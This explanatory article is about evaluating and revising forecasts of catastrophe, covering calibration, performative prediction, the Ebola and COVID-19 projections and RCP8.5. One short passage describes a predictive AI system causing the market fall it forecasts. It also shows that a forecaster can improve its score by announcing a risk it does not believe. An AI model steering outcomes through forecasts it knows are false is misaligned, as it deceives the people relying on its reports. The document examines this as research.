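# How experts have revised forecasts of catastrophe, and what AI risk forecasters can learn

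## What a catastrophe forecast is and how it can turn out

A catastrophe forecast is a testable statement about how likely some large harm is or when it will come. Epidemiologists have made such forecasts about influenza, economists about financial crashes, physicists about nuclear war, and AI researchers about the systems they build. Some of these forecasts came true, but many did not, and a few of those probably failed because people took them seriously and acted to prevent the harm. So experts who issue a warning often have to raise, lower, defend or withdraw it later, and how well they can do that depends a good deal on what they originally claimed.

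### Forecasts, conditional forecasts, projections and scenarios

If a family with a flight to catch says "There's a 70% chance we miss it", that is a forecast, a claim about what will happen, all things considered. By evening everyone will know whether they missed the flight. "If we leave after eight, the chance is 90%" is a conditional forecast, which events can test only if the family does leave after eight. A projection is the output of a model for given assumptions. For example, a route planner may calculate that a 90 km drive takes an hour and a half if the car travels at 60 km/h, without predicting that traffic will move at that speed. "We leave at eight, roadworks close a lane, the car park is full and the desk shuts as we arrive" is a scenario, one internally consistent story of the future, which may have no probability attached.

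The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, states in its *Annex I Glossary* that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". An older IPCC definition, which the Swiss climate service (NCCS) reprints in *Projection*, describes projections as conditional on assumptions that may or may not come true. But in the survey behind Bray and von Storch's *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, about 29% of climate scientists associated projections with probable developments, contrary to the official guidelines.

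Gan (2023), in *No uncertain terms*, separates forecasts from projections more strictly than most. Gan would have US health authorities call their weekly COVID-19 "forecasts" projections, because the number of patients next month, unlike tomorrow's snow, depends on how people behave. That seems too strict, since a forecaster can include a guess about behaviour in the stated probability, though people who hear the forecast may then change their behaviour and make it wrong.

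The distinction matters most when projections are evaluated. From December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead, usually under four sets of assumptions at a time. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) found that new virus variants invalidated the assumptions in 7 of the 14 public rounds, on average 22 weeks in. A model that projected a winter without Omicron, the variant that emerged in late 2021, may still have been a good model. They therefore evaluated the models only on the 31% of scenario and week combinations where the assumptions had stayed close to reality.

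### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Similarly, a 95% range should contain the true figure 95% of the time. For weekly COVID-19 cases, Howerton and colleagues found that the typical single model's 95% range contained the true figure only 40% of the time. Pooling the models raised that to 79%, but the pooled forecasts were still overconfident.

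The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose it rains on seven days out of ten. A forecaster who said 70% every day scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each wet day and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on each dry day, an average of 0.21. A forecaster who said 90% every day averages 0.25, as does one who said 50%.

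If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score "proper" if honest forecasts minimise its expected value. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that such scores reward sharpness as well as calibration. Someone who said 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one would be as well calibrated as the 70% forecaster but far more useful, and would score 0.

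### Why rare events barely test a forecaster

This works for rain because a forecaster collects a result every day. But suppose one expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year, another puts it at 10%, and five years pass without one. The probability of five quiet years is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, if the first expert is right, and 0.90⁵, or about 0.59, if the second is right, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. An observer who initially thought both equally likely to be right should now give the first expert about a 62% chance of being right, which doesn't refute either expert.

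Each further year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds in favor of the 1% expert by only 1.1, so it takes 32 such years to reach 20 to 1. A single catastrophe multiplies the odds in favor of the 10% expert by 10. Brier scores do not help much either. After five quiet years, the 1% expert averages 0.0001 and the 10% expert 0.01, and both scores look excellent. A third person who said there was no danger has a perfect score of 0.

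Real catastrophes are rare enough for this to bite. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year, and puts the rate for events that kill 10% at about 0.2%. At 0.2% a year, a forecaster could work for forty years and have a 92% chance of never seeing one. (Even these rates are shaky. The recorded number of catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, famines included, and better record-keeping very likely explains part of it.)

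### Four outcomes and four verdicts

Many warnings are flat claims that a harm is coming unless somebody acts, with no probability such as "1% a year". Afterwards, it is usually easy to establish whether people acted and whether the harm came.

| | Harm came | No harm came |
|---|---|---|
| **People acted** | Pandemic influenza, 1957: vindicated | Swine flu, 1976: wrong. Spread of nuclear weapons after 1963: averted or undecided |
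| **People did not act** | Financial crisis, 2007–08: vindicated | Autism from the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine, 1998: wrong |

The cases in the left-hand column are easy to judge. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, reports that US health authorities had a vaccine in 1957, but the pandemic arrived earlier than they expected. They had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began, and about 70,000 people died. Before the crash of 2007–08, a few economists forecast a crisis that regulators did not prevent. Both warnings were vindicated because roughly the harm they described occurred.

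The top right-hand cell, where people acted and nothing happened, is the hard one to judge, because either the action prevented the harm (averted harm) or the harm was never coming (a false alarm). In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with an influenza strain resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The programme reached 40 million of 200 million Americans, and the epidemic never came. Vaccination cannot explain that, since the virus did not spread among the other 160 million either, so the forecast counts as "wrong".

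In the early 1960s, President Kennedy forecast perhaps 25 nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, report that only ten states have ever developed the weapons, although by some estimates up to 56 had the capability at some point, and they credit policy with part of the difference. If they are right, the verdict is "averted". But a state that could build a bomb and did not may not have wanted one, so on those figures alone "undecided" is the safer verdict. "Undecided" also covers warnings whose date has not yet passed. Moving from "undecided" to one of the other verdicts requires separate evidence of what would have happened had people acted differently.

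A forecast can fall in the bottom right-hand cell because the warning was wrong or because people were lucky. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, no health agency restricted the vaccine, and large studies later found no association, so that warning was wrong. Luck may explain the absence of a nuclear war. Beard and Bronson cite one estimate that puts the probability of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61%, and add that nobody may ever know the true figure.

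All four verdicts require a threshold for "harm came", preferably one set beforehand. For example, the US Department of Agriculture expected southern corn leaf blight to return in 1971, and it did, but it didn't devastate the crop. A forecast can also be wrong without the people who made it having been foolish. Hansen and Tickner think it far from obvious that the 1976 vaccination decision was an overreaction, given what scientists then believed about influenza cycles. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in a given year, a year without one can be used to score the forecast, but it can't show that the forecast was right or wrong.

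### Which warnings people remember

Nobody has a full list of expert warnings, so people rely on the cases they remember, which tend to be the ones that proved dramatically right or wrong.

After a disaster, people focus on who foresaw it and who did not. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people (Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015). Lerch and colleagues used a simulation to show why judging forecasters only on extreme events is misleading. They drew 10,000 outcomes, each partly foreseeable and partly due to chance. One simulated forecaster knew everything about the foreseeable part. Another, the "extremist", added a large constant to each of the first forecaster's forecasts. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times higher across all outcomes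 (6.96 against 0.67), but lower across the most extreme 5% (1.61 against 2.12). An honest forecast nearly always falls short of an extreme outcome, because chance is part of what made the outcome extreme.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that experts who expect scrutiny only after a disaster have an incentive to exaggerate, because a false alarm has no consequences for them if nobody checks it.

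Sometimes people do check whether a forecast came true, and then the bias runs the other way, toward forecasts that failed. Failed prophecies of doom make good stories, and no one would be left to write about the most extreme ones if they came true. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) point out in *Apocalypse now?* that people observe apocalyptic forecasts only when they fail.

### Attempts at a count

A few researchers have tried to count cases instead of relying on anecdotes. In the largest such effort, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched for cases in which someone had accused regulators of acting against a nonexistent danger. They found 88 and compared each with the current science, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. They counted a case as a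 false alarm if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met this standard: swine flu, the US warning label on saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and for another third the science was still unsettled.

Hansen and Tickner conclude from this that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. The count doesn't support that conclusion, because every case in it came from somebody's list of supposed overreactions, so it can't show what share of warnings in general are false alarms. The definition also excludes mistaken alarms that led to no regulation, such as the MMR scare. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real", and Hansen and Tickner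 accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. The count does support a narrower but useful conclusion, that published lists of famous false alarms are unreliable, because most of the risks they include are either real or unsettled.

The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample. For *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies over health and technology from 1948 to 1971, which Edward Lawless had collected in a 1977 book, and checked what scientists had since concluded. According to a review in the magazine *Resources*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Lawless had chosen the cases before the science on many of them was settled, which removes much of the hindsight bias. Warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution held up more often than those from government agents or campaigners. The amount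 of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was valid. The sample is small, though, and leaves out warnings that never became public controversies.

Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of apocalyptic climate catastrophe made since 1970. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university, 48 of the predicted dates had passed by the end of 2020 without the predicted event, and about 43% of the 79 predictions mentioned no uncertainty. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in less than half of theirs.

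The failure of all 48 expired predictions does not give the failure rate of climate science. The collection includes public figures such as Prince Charles, whose warnings were conditional on nobody acting. The expired predictions also skew towards short horizons. Only 11 of the 79 predictions date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 expired ones were made later, and those could have expired by 2020 only if they looked less than about twenty years ahead. Predictions from the same period with longer horizons had not yet expired.

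All three counts worked backwards from warnings that somebody had already noticed. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, instead asks experts for probabilities before the outcome is known. Its paper *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* covers 69 bad events, including ones that never happened, with an average of 254 expert forecasts per event. It finds that the events happened less often than the experts' probabilities implied. These were political setbacks, some of them violent, but far less severe than a global catastrophe.

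## Stating a forecast that people may act on

When a health agency announces a 70% chance of an epidemic, people may stay at home and governments may send doctors, which may change the risk. Agencies often publish forecasts to prompt such responses. But if the risk depends partly on the announced number, it is not obvious which number would be accurate, or whether any number would be.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

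The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his 1928 argument that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and invalidated the forecast.

The sociologist Robert Merton described two ways a prediction can affect its own outcome. His 1936 paper on the unintended consequences of action gave the example of Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. The prediction helped persuade workers to organise, and their unions then slowed the trend. This is a self-defeating prophecy, one that fails because people act on it. In 1948 Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes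 his description of how it begins, with "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior". The new behaviour then makes the false belief true. In Merton's example, a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank.

The philosopher Karl Popper called any influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek legend in which a prophecy sets off the events that lead Oedipus to kill his father. In Popper's example, someone predicts that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Traders who believe the prediction sell on the third day, so prices fall a day early and the prediction is wrong.

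Most warnings of catastrophe are meant to help prevent it, but a regulator who announces that a bank may fail can cause it to fail.

### When a public forecast can still come true

Morgenstern's argument has a gap, because a forecast may change the outcome and still match the outcome it produces. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, showed that such a forecast exists under a fairly mild condition. In Simon's case, some voters switch to the predicted winner (the bandwagon effect) and others to the predicted loser (the underdog effect), so a forecast that would have been correct if kept private may become incorrect when a pollster publishes it.

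Let p be the published probability of some harm, and f(p) the true probability once people have read the forecast and reacted. The forecast is self-consistent if p = f(p), meaning that it is correct even after people react to it. Such a forecast exists if f is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the gap f(p) − p is zero or above at p = 0 and zero or below at p = 1. Since the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero at some value of p.

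Suppose publishing a forecast of p leads to a real risk of f(p) = 0.4 − 0.3p, so each extra 10 percentage points of published risk prompts enough precaution to remove 3 points of real risk. The forecast is right when p = 0.4 − 0.3p, which gives 1.3p = 0.4, so p is about 0.31, or 31%.

The forecaster could find this number by trial and error, given enough similar cases to measure the true risk after each announcement. Announcing 40% brings the risk down to 28%. If the forecaster announces 28% next time, people relax and the risk rises to 31.6%. Announcing 31.6% then gives 30.5%. Each forecast misses the true risk by less than a third as much as the one before.

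Now suppose instead that a government will act on any forecast of 20% or more, and that its action cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. Announcing a figure of 20% or more then lowers the risk to 5%, while announcing a lower one leaves it at 30%, so no single figure can match the risk that results from announcing it.

How often real reactions are continuous is disputed. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some social scientists consider continuous reactions unrealistic and conclude that the 1954 result rarely applies. Governments do declare emergencies at thresholds, which supports this view. But a forecaster seldom knows exactly where the threshold is, so the forecaster's estimate of the chance of action rises gradually with the published risk instead of jumping. If that chance rises steadily from zero at a published risk of 15% to 100% at 25%, a self-consistent forecast exists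 again, at about 19.3%.

A forecast of 19.3% is not very attractive, though, because it leaves only a 43% chance that the government acts, whereas announcing 25% would have guaranteed action and cut the risk to 5%. Forecasters also can't find it by trial and error. If a forecaster starts by announcing 20%, the true risk becomes 17.5%. Announcing 17.5% raises the risk to 23.75%, and announcing 23.75% lowers it to about 8%. A forecaster who keeps updating this way ends up alternating between 30% and 5% forever.

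Self-fulfilling prophecies have the opposite problem, because more than one forecast can be accurate. If a regulator gives Merton's bank a 2% chance of failing, depositors may stay calm and the chance may be 2%. If the regulator says 90%, they panic and the chance may be 90%. Both forecasts can be accurate, so a forecaster who aims only for accuracy has no reason to choose the harmless one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats this as a safety problem for AI systems trained to predict. A system that forecasts share prices for investors could predict a fall and cause the sell-off that makes its prediction correct.

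### Publishing two conditional forecasts

In the threshold case, the forecaster can say "30% if the government does not act, 5% if it does". Both statements can be true at once, whatever the government decides. The forecaster also no longer needs to guess how the government will react, a political question that may be harder than the one about the harm. Climate scientists similarly publish several emissions scenarios, and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, has since been followed by conditional forecasts from the same team.

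When a forecaster gives one probability of catastrophe if the government acts and another if it does not, events can test only one of them. If the government acts, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, and a no-action figure of 3% or 90% fits the outcome as well as 30% does. This can tempt a forecaster who wants action to exaggerate the no-action figure, because a higher figure makes action more likely, and action makes it less likely that anyone will expose the exaggeration. To check that figure, researchers need evidence of what happens without action, for example from places where nobody acted or from the weeks before anyone did.

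The method also fails if publishing the forecast affects the harm in any way other than through the action it names. If ordinary people read "30%" and take their own precautions, the risk without government action is no longer 30%. A forecaster can widen the condition to "if nobody changes their behaviour", but that condition is unlikely to hold once the forecast is published.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

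Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when companies began to use predictive models on people. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and traffic builds up. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues built a general theory of models that change the data they predict, and distinguished two ways such a model can be good.

A model is performatively stable if, on the data that followed its release, no other model would have had lower error. This comparison holds the data fixed, even though releasing a different model could have produced different data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error of all models when each is judged on the data that its own release would produce. A model can have either property without the other.

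The stable model is a later version of the self-consistent forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data leads to a unique stable model if people's reactions are weak enough. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's version of the theorem, each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Here ε is how strongly the data respond to the model, β is how sensitive the slope of the error measure is to the data, and γ is how sharply the error measure curves. For squared error β equals γ, so retraining works when ε is below 1. Trial and error succeeded in the first example above, where ε is 0.3, but ended in a cycle in the smoothed threshold case, where ε is 2.5 near the solution.

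The optimal forecast is more troubling, because it can be dishonest. The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast cannot affect the event. If publishing the forecast changes the risk, the expected score is (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), and the choice of p affects both terms. In the first example, the self-consistent forecast of 31% has an expected score of 0.2130. Announcing 34% gives a slightly better (lower) score of 0.2110, even though the true risk is then about 30%, because the exaggeration makes the harm rarer and rarer events are easier to predict. In the threshold example, the forecaster gets the best possible score by announcing exactly 20%, knowing that this will make the true risk 5%.

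Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way to get a good score "steering", as opposed to learning. They worry about it mainly on digital platforms, which can push customers toward whatever is easiest to predict. Steering the public away from an epidemic looks more benign, but it still means announcing a number the forecaster does not believe. If the public finds out, it may trust the next forecast less.

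Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers because the data that follow a stable model never contradict it, even if a different model would have led to much smaller errors. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and one in which retraining leads to the worst model available.

Later work has looked for weaker guarantees that are easier to obtain. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster who meets a demanding version of calibration, on the outcomes that the forecasts produce, is also close to stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to random mixtures of models. The threshold example has a solution of this kind. If the forecaster announces 20% in two cases out of five, chosen at random,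 and 19.9% in the others, the government acts in 40% of cases, and the harm occurs in 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20% of them, as announced. The forecaster's record over a thousand cases would look excellent. But each announcement is badly wrong about its own case, so this solution doesn't help with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

### The Ebola projection of 2014

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example of the problem, a disease forecast that appears wrong afterwards largely because officials acted on it. The obvious candidate for a real case is the Ebola projection that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published on 23 September 2014.

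By the end of August, West Africa had reported 3,685 cases, and the number in Liberia was doubling every 15 to 20 days. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues used a spreadsheet model that sorted patients by how well they were isolated. Patients in treatment units, or at home with precautions and a safe burial if they died, infected fewer than one other person each on average. Patients at home without isolation infected more. The epidemic would therefore shrink once enough patients were isolated.

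The model projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if trends continued without further intervention or changes in behaviour. The CDC multiplied this by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases, which gave 1.4 million. It derived the 2.5 by comparing the model's number of occupied hospital beds with an expert estimate for a single day. The model also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were effectively isolated by late December. In one version, delaying the start of the response by a month from 23 September raised the peak from 1,335 to 4,178 new cases a day.

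The CDC published a pair of conditional forecasts and added that the higher figures would become "very unlikely" as promised aid arrived. The press mostly repeated the larger forecast. Sheridan (2014), in *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, at least described it as a worst-case scenario in the opening sentence. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* carried the headline "1.4 Million Cases Predicted By January, CDC Says", though the article gave the condition and the hopeful alternative. The CDC's own *Questions and Answers* on the projection also encouraged an alarming reading by calling the estimates "a warning and a call to action".

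On 19 November, when about 14,000 cases had been reported, CDC director Tom Frieden said the summer's projections would not come true (Stobbe 2014, *US official drops worst-case Ebola estimate*). The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with 28,610 reported cases, about 5% of the 550,000 projected for two countries by January.

Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, defended the model on two grounds. They credited its worst case with helping to stimulate a "massive global response" and pointed to the forecast that events could test. For Liberia, the model gave 10,000 to 27,000 cases by 21 January if urgent action followed, and they put the actual number at 8,500 to 24,000. (The upper figures apparently include unreported cases, so only the lower ones are counts.) This is good evidence for the forecast with action, but much weaker evidence for the worst case of 1.4 million.

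In Liberia, the CDC's projection probably did not prompt the action that turned the epidemic around, because cases seem to have started falling before it was published. Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases*, used treatment-unit admissions, laboratory tests and collections of dead bodies to track the epidemic in the county around Monrovia, which had about half of Liberia's cases. They put the peak in mid-September, around a week before the CDC published its projection. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* reports that cases in Lofa County were already falling towards the end of August. The 11 treatment units that the US military then built in Liberia treated a total of 28 Ebola patients, according to Stars and Stripes, citing the New York Times. All but one of the units opened after 22 December.

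CDC staff were running these models for officials in early September, so the numbers may have influenced decisions before the public saw them. President Obama announced the deployment of troops on 16 September. By March 2015 ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid, according to *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues. The aid may have mattered more in Sierra Leone, where the epidemic peaked later, than in Liberia. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* finds no single explanation for Liberia's success, and lists early treatment beds, burial teams, government leadership and the efforts of communities themselves. The forecast's no-action condition failed because people did act, but many of them were reacting to deaths around them and not to the CDC's forecast.

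A later CDC analysis gives some idea of how far off the no-action figure was. The original model implied that Liberia would report about 23,000 cases by 31 October without further action, but it reported 6,525. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, refitted the model to newer data and estimated that isolating patients from 23 September onward had prevented 9,097 cases. Adding those to the cases in the refitted model gives about 15,300, a third below 23,000, even though the new calculation assumed no isolation after 23 September and the old one assumed a little. The remaining gap probably reflects precautions people took before that date, or an initial growth rate that was too high.

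Critics think the growth rate accounts for much of the CDC's overestimate. Chretien, Riley and George (2015) found in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* that 18 of 22 published models that assumed no new response overestimated the number of cases. Some overestimation is to be expected if the response worked. However, Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) showed in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* that growth in individual districts was slower than exponential from early on, even in Guéckédou, Guinea, before any large-scale intervention. They suggest two reasons: frightened people changed their behaviour, and Ebola spread mostly within households and at funerals, where it soon ran out of new people to infect. The CDC had explicitly assumed that behaviour would not change, but failing to account for how Ebola spread was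 an error in its model, which would have made its forecast of 1.4 million cases too high even if nobody had done anything.

The CDC paper cautioned that projections of three months or less might be more appropriate, but it projected almost five months past the end of its data. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, add that widely used methods of fitting such models can produce large errors together with far too much confidence. Even so, Chowell and colleagues believe that the dire early estimates probably prompted the international response, and see them as useful advocacy. They would call any epidemic forecast more than a few weeks ahead an evaluation of scenarios.

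### The Imperial College report of March 2020

*Models overestimate Ebola cases* (Butler, 2014) quotes Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London urging modellers to do their best to "communicate the many uncertainties". On 16 March 2020, Ferguson's team published the best-known projection of the COVID-19 pandemic.

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a simulation built for influenza, in which people infect each other at home, school and work and in the community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They projected that if governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour, which they called "unlikely", 81% of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

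They then compared two kinds of action, mitigation and suppression. Mitigation meant isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping older people apart from others. It would roughly halve the deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain, but patients would still need eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. Suppression meant reducing everyone's contacts, and probably closing schools, until a vaccine arrived. *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* reports that the estimates for the strongest measures ranged from 5,600 to 48,000 British deaths, with a best estimate of 20,000.

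According to *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*, the Daily Telegraph described the figures as "terrifying" the next day. Within days, the British government reversed its policy and imposed restrictions. In *How models change the world*, White calls the report pivotal in that change.

On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000 and could be much lower. He had not revised the forecast. The figure matched the best estimate for strong action that his team had published nine days earlier, and that estimate now applied because the government had acted. Some commentators presented the figure as a retreat from 510,000, but Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, found that the news report they relied on did not support them, since Ferguson was assuming continued restrictions and extra hospital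 capacity.

That half did poorly. British deaths passed 20,000 in late April and 40,000 in early June, still within the published range but twice the best estimate. By mid-2022 the total was above 200,000, and more than a million Americans had died. By then neither condition described what had happened, because governments had repeatedly relaxed and reimposed restrictions, and vaccines had arrived. A toll of 200,000 despite restrictions and vaccines makes several hundred thousand deaths without them plausible, but it cannot confirm the forecast of 510,000.

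The critics focus on the assumptions. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* criticizes the team for omitting the precise algorithm from the report and for taking its fatality estimates from a preprint that Ferguson had co-written. *The coronavirus response* examines what the modellers had to assume to draw curves with and without each intervention. Both papers raise fair questions about a number that no one could check against events.

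The main quantitative defence of the no-action projection also comes from Imperial College London, whose *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* reports an estimate for 11 countries up to early May 2020. Such an estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without the measures. If the model assumes that people would have carried on as normal, the estimate attributes to the measures the effect of any caution people would have shown anyway, and Ferguson and colleagues had themselves considered such caution "highly likely". The estimate is therefore weak support for the no-action projection, which relies on the same assumption.

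Philosophers have asked whether accuracy is the right standard for such a model. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) argues that the Imperial model may have changed the pandemic by influencing scientific advisers, government policy and individual behaviour. Such influence can make the model's predictions wrong, but the paper treats changing the course of the epidemic as a second way for the model to succeed. *Making pandemics big* (Rhodes and Lancaster, 2022) goes further, arguing that a model's fit to the situation in which officials must decide matters at least as much as its fit to the data.

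Influence is a flawed standard because a false number can meet it just as well as a true one. In the threshold example, a forecaster who announces 20% while knowing the risk will be 5% changes the course of events for the better. Ferguson and colleagues did not do this, since they printed the condition beside the figure. But the influence on individuals that van Basshuysen and colleagues describe shows a limit of stating the condition. The figure of 510,000 deaths was conditional on the public carrying on as normal, which was hardly possible once the figure was in the newspapers.

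## Choosing between a worst-case scenario and a probability

Ferguson's team estimated the death toll for an outcome it called unlikely, but did not say how unlikely. Climate scientists did much the same for fifteen years with a high-emissions scenario called RCP8.5, which they replaced in 2026. Astronomers who track asteroids instead publish a probability of impact and recalculate it whenever new observations arrive, sometimes several times in a week.

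### What RCP8.5 assumed

Any calculation of future warming depends on an assumption about how much greenhouse gas people will emit. Climate modelling groups therefore agree on a small set of emissions scenarios, run them and compare the results, in a recurring exercise called the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). In 2007 they needed a new set quickly. *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (Gavin Schmidt, 2026) describes how, to save time, researchers first chose four paths for greenhouse gas levels that together spanned 99% of the published scenarios, and left the social and economic stories behind them for later.

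They called these paths Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs, and numbered each by its radiative forcing in 2100, which is the extra energy that the added gases trap, in watts per square metre. The highest was RCP8.5. *RCP 8.5*, by the team that built it (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011), describes a world with a large population, slow income growth, modest technical progress and no climate policy. In this world, coal use grows about fivefold by 2100 and annual carbon dioxide emissions triple. The IPCC's 2013 report projected that this path would warm the world by about 4.3°C above pre-industrial levels by the last two decades of the century.

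*On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, places RCP8.5 at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. The percentile only ranks RCP8.5 among published scenarios, which researchers produce to explore assumptions and not in proportion to their likelihood, so it doesn't imply a 10% chance of emissions at least as high. Even a true 10% chance would have applied only to a world without climate policy. Emissions that high were hardly possible with climate policy in place, so someone who gave a world without it a 50% chance would have put the overall probability at about 5%.

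### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Many researchers nonetheless described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", or what would happen if the world did nothing. Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The energy modellers called RCP8.5 a "baseline", meaning a no-policy case used to measure the effect of policies. They had other baselines, some with emissions as low as those in RCP4.5. But RCP8.5 was the only no-policy case among the four pathways that climate scientists received, so they could easily mistake it for what would happen without climate policy.

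RCP8.5 also looked realistic when it appeared. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, global emissions had just risen 30% in a decade and coal use nearly 50%, and emissions stayed roughly on the RCP8.5 path until the early 2010s. Since then they have been closer to RCP4.5.

Climate scientists also had a technical reason to favour the highest scenario. Strong warming stands out from natural variation in the weather, so researchers who want to know how a crop or a glacier responds to heat get a clearer answer from RCP8.5 than from a milder scenario. They can use it this way without thinking it likely. But Gavin Schmidt complains that consultants and banks have used CMIP projections as if they were real predictions, and that people planning for climate change have often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely one.

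Some senior scientists defended the label. The political scientist Roger Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes a 2021 statement by Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They wrote that RCP8.5 had long been described as a "business-as-usual" pathway, with continued emphasis on fossil fuels and no climate policies, and that this "remains 100% accurate". That is a fair description of what the scenario contains, but many governments had climate policies by 2021, so a world without any was no longer business as usual.

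### From criticism to replacement

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi made the most damaging criticism in 2017. They looked at the coal. A fivefold rise would be unprecedented, they argued, and might require more coal than anyone could recover. The scenario even had people turning coal into liquid fuel for vehicles once oil ran short. They called such a return to coal "exceptionally unlikely". (Pielke gives the rise in coal energy as about eightfold, probably because he counts from an earlier year, when the world burned less.)

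In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) criticised how people used RCP8.5. They asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines would improve policy. By then SSP5-8.5 had succeeded RCP8.5, reaching the same forcing with a more detailed account of fossil-fuelled economic growth. The IPCC used SSP5-8.5 as the highest scenario in its 2021 report. It assigned no likelihood to any of the report's scenarios, but noted elsewhere in the report that the likelihood of emissions this high was considered low.

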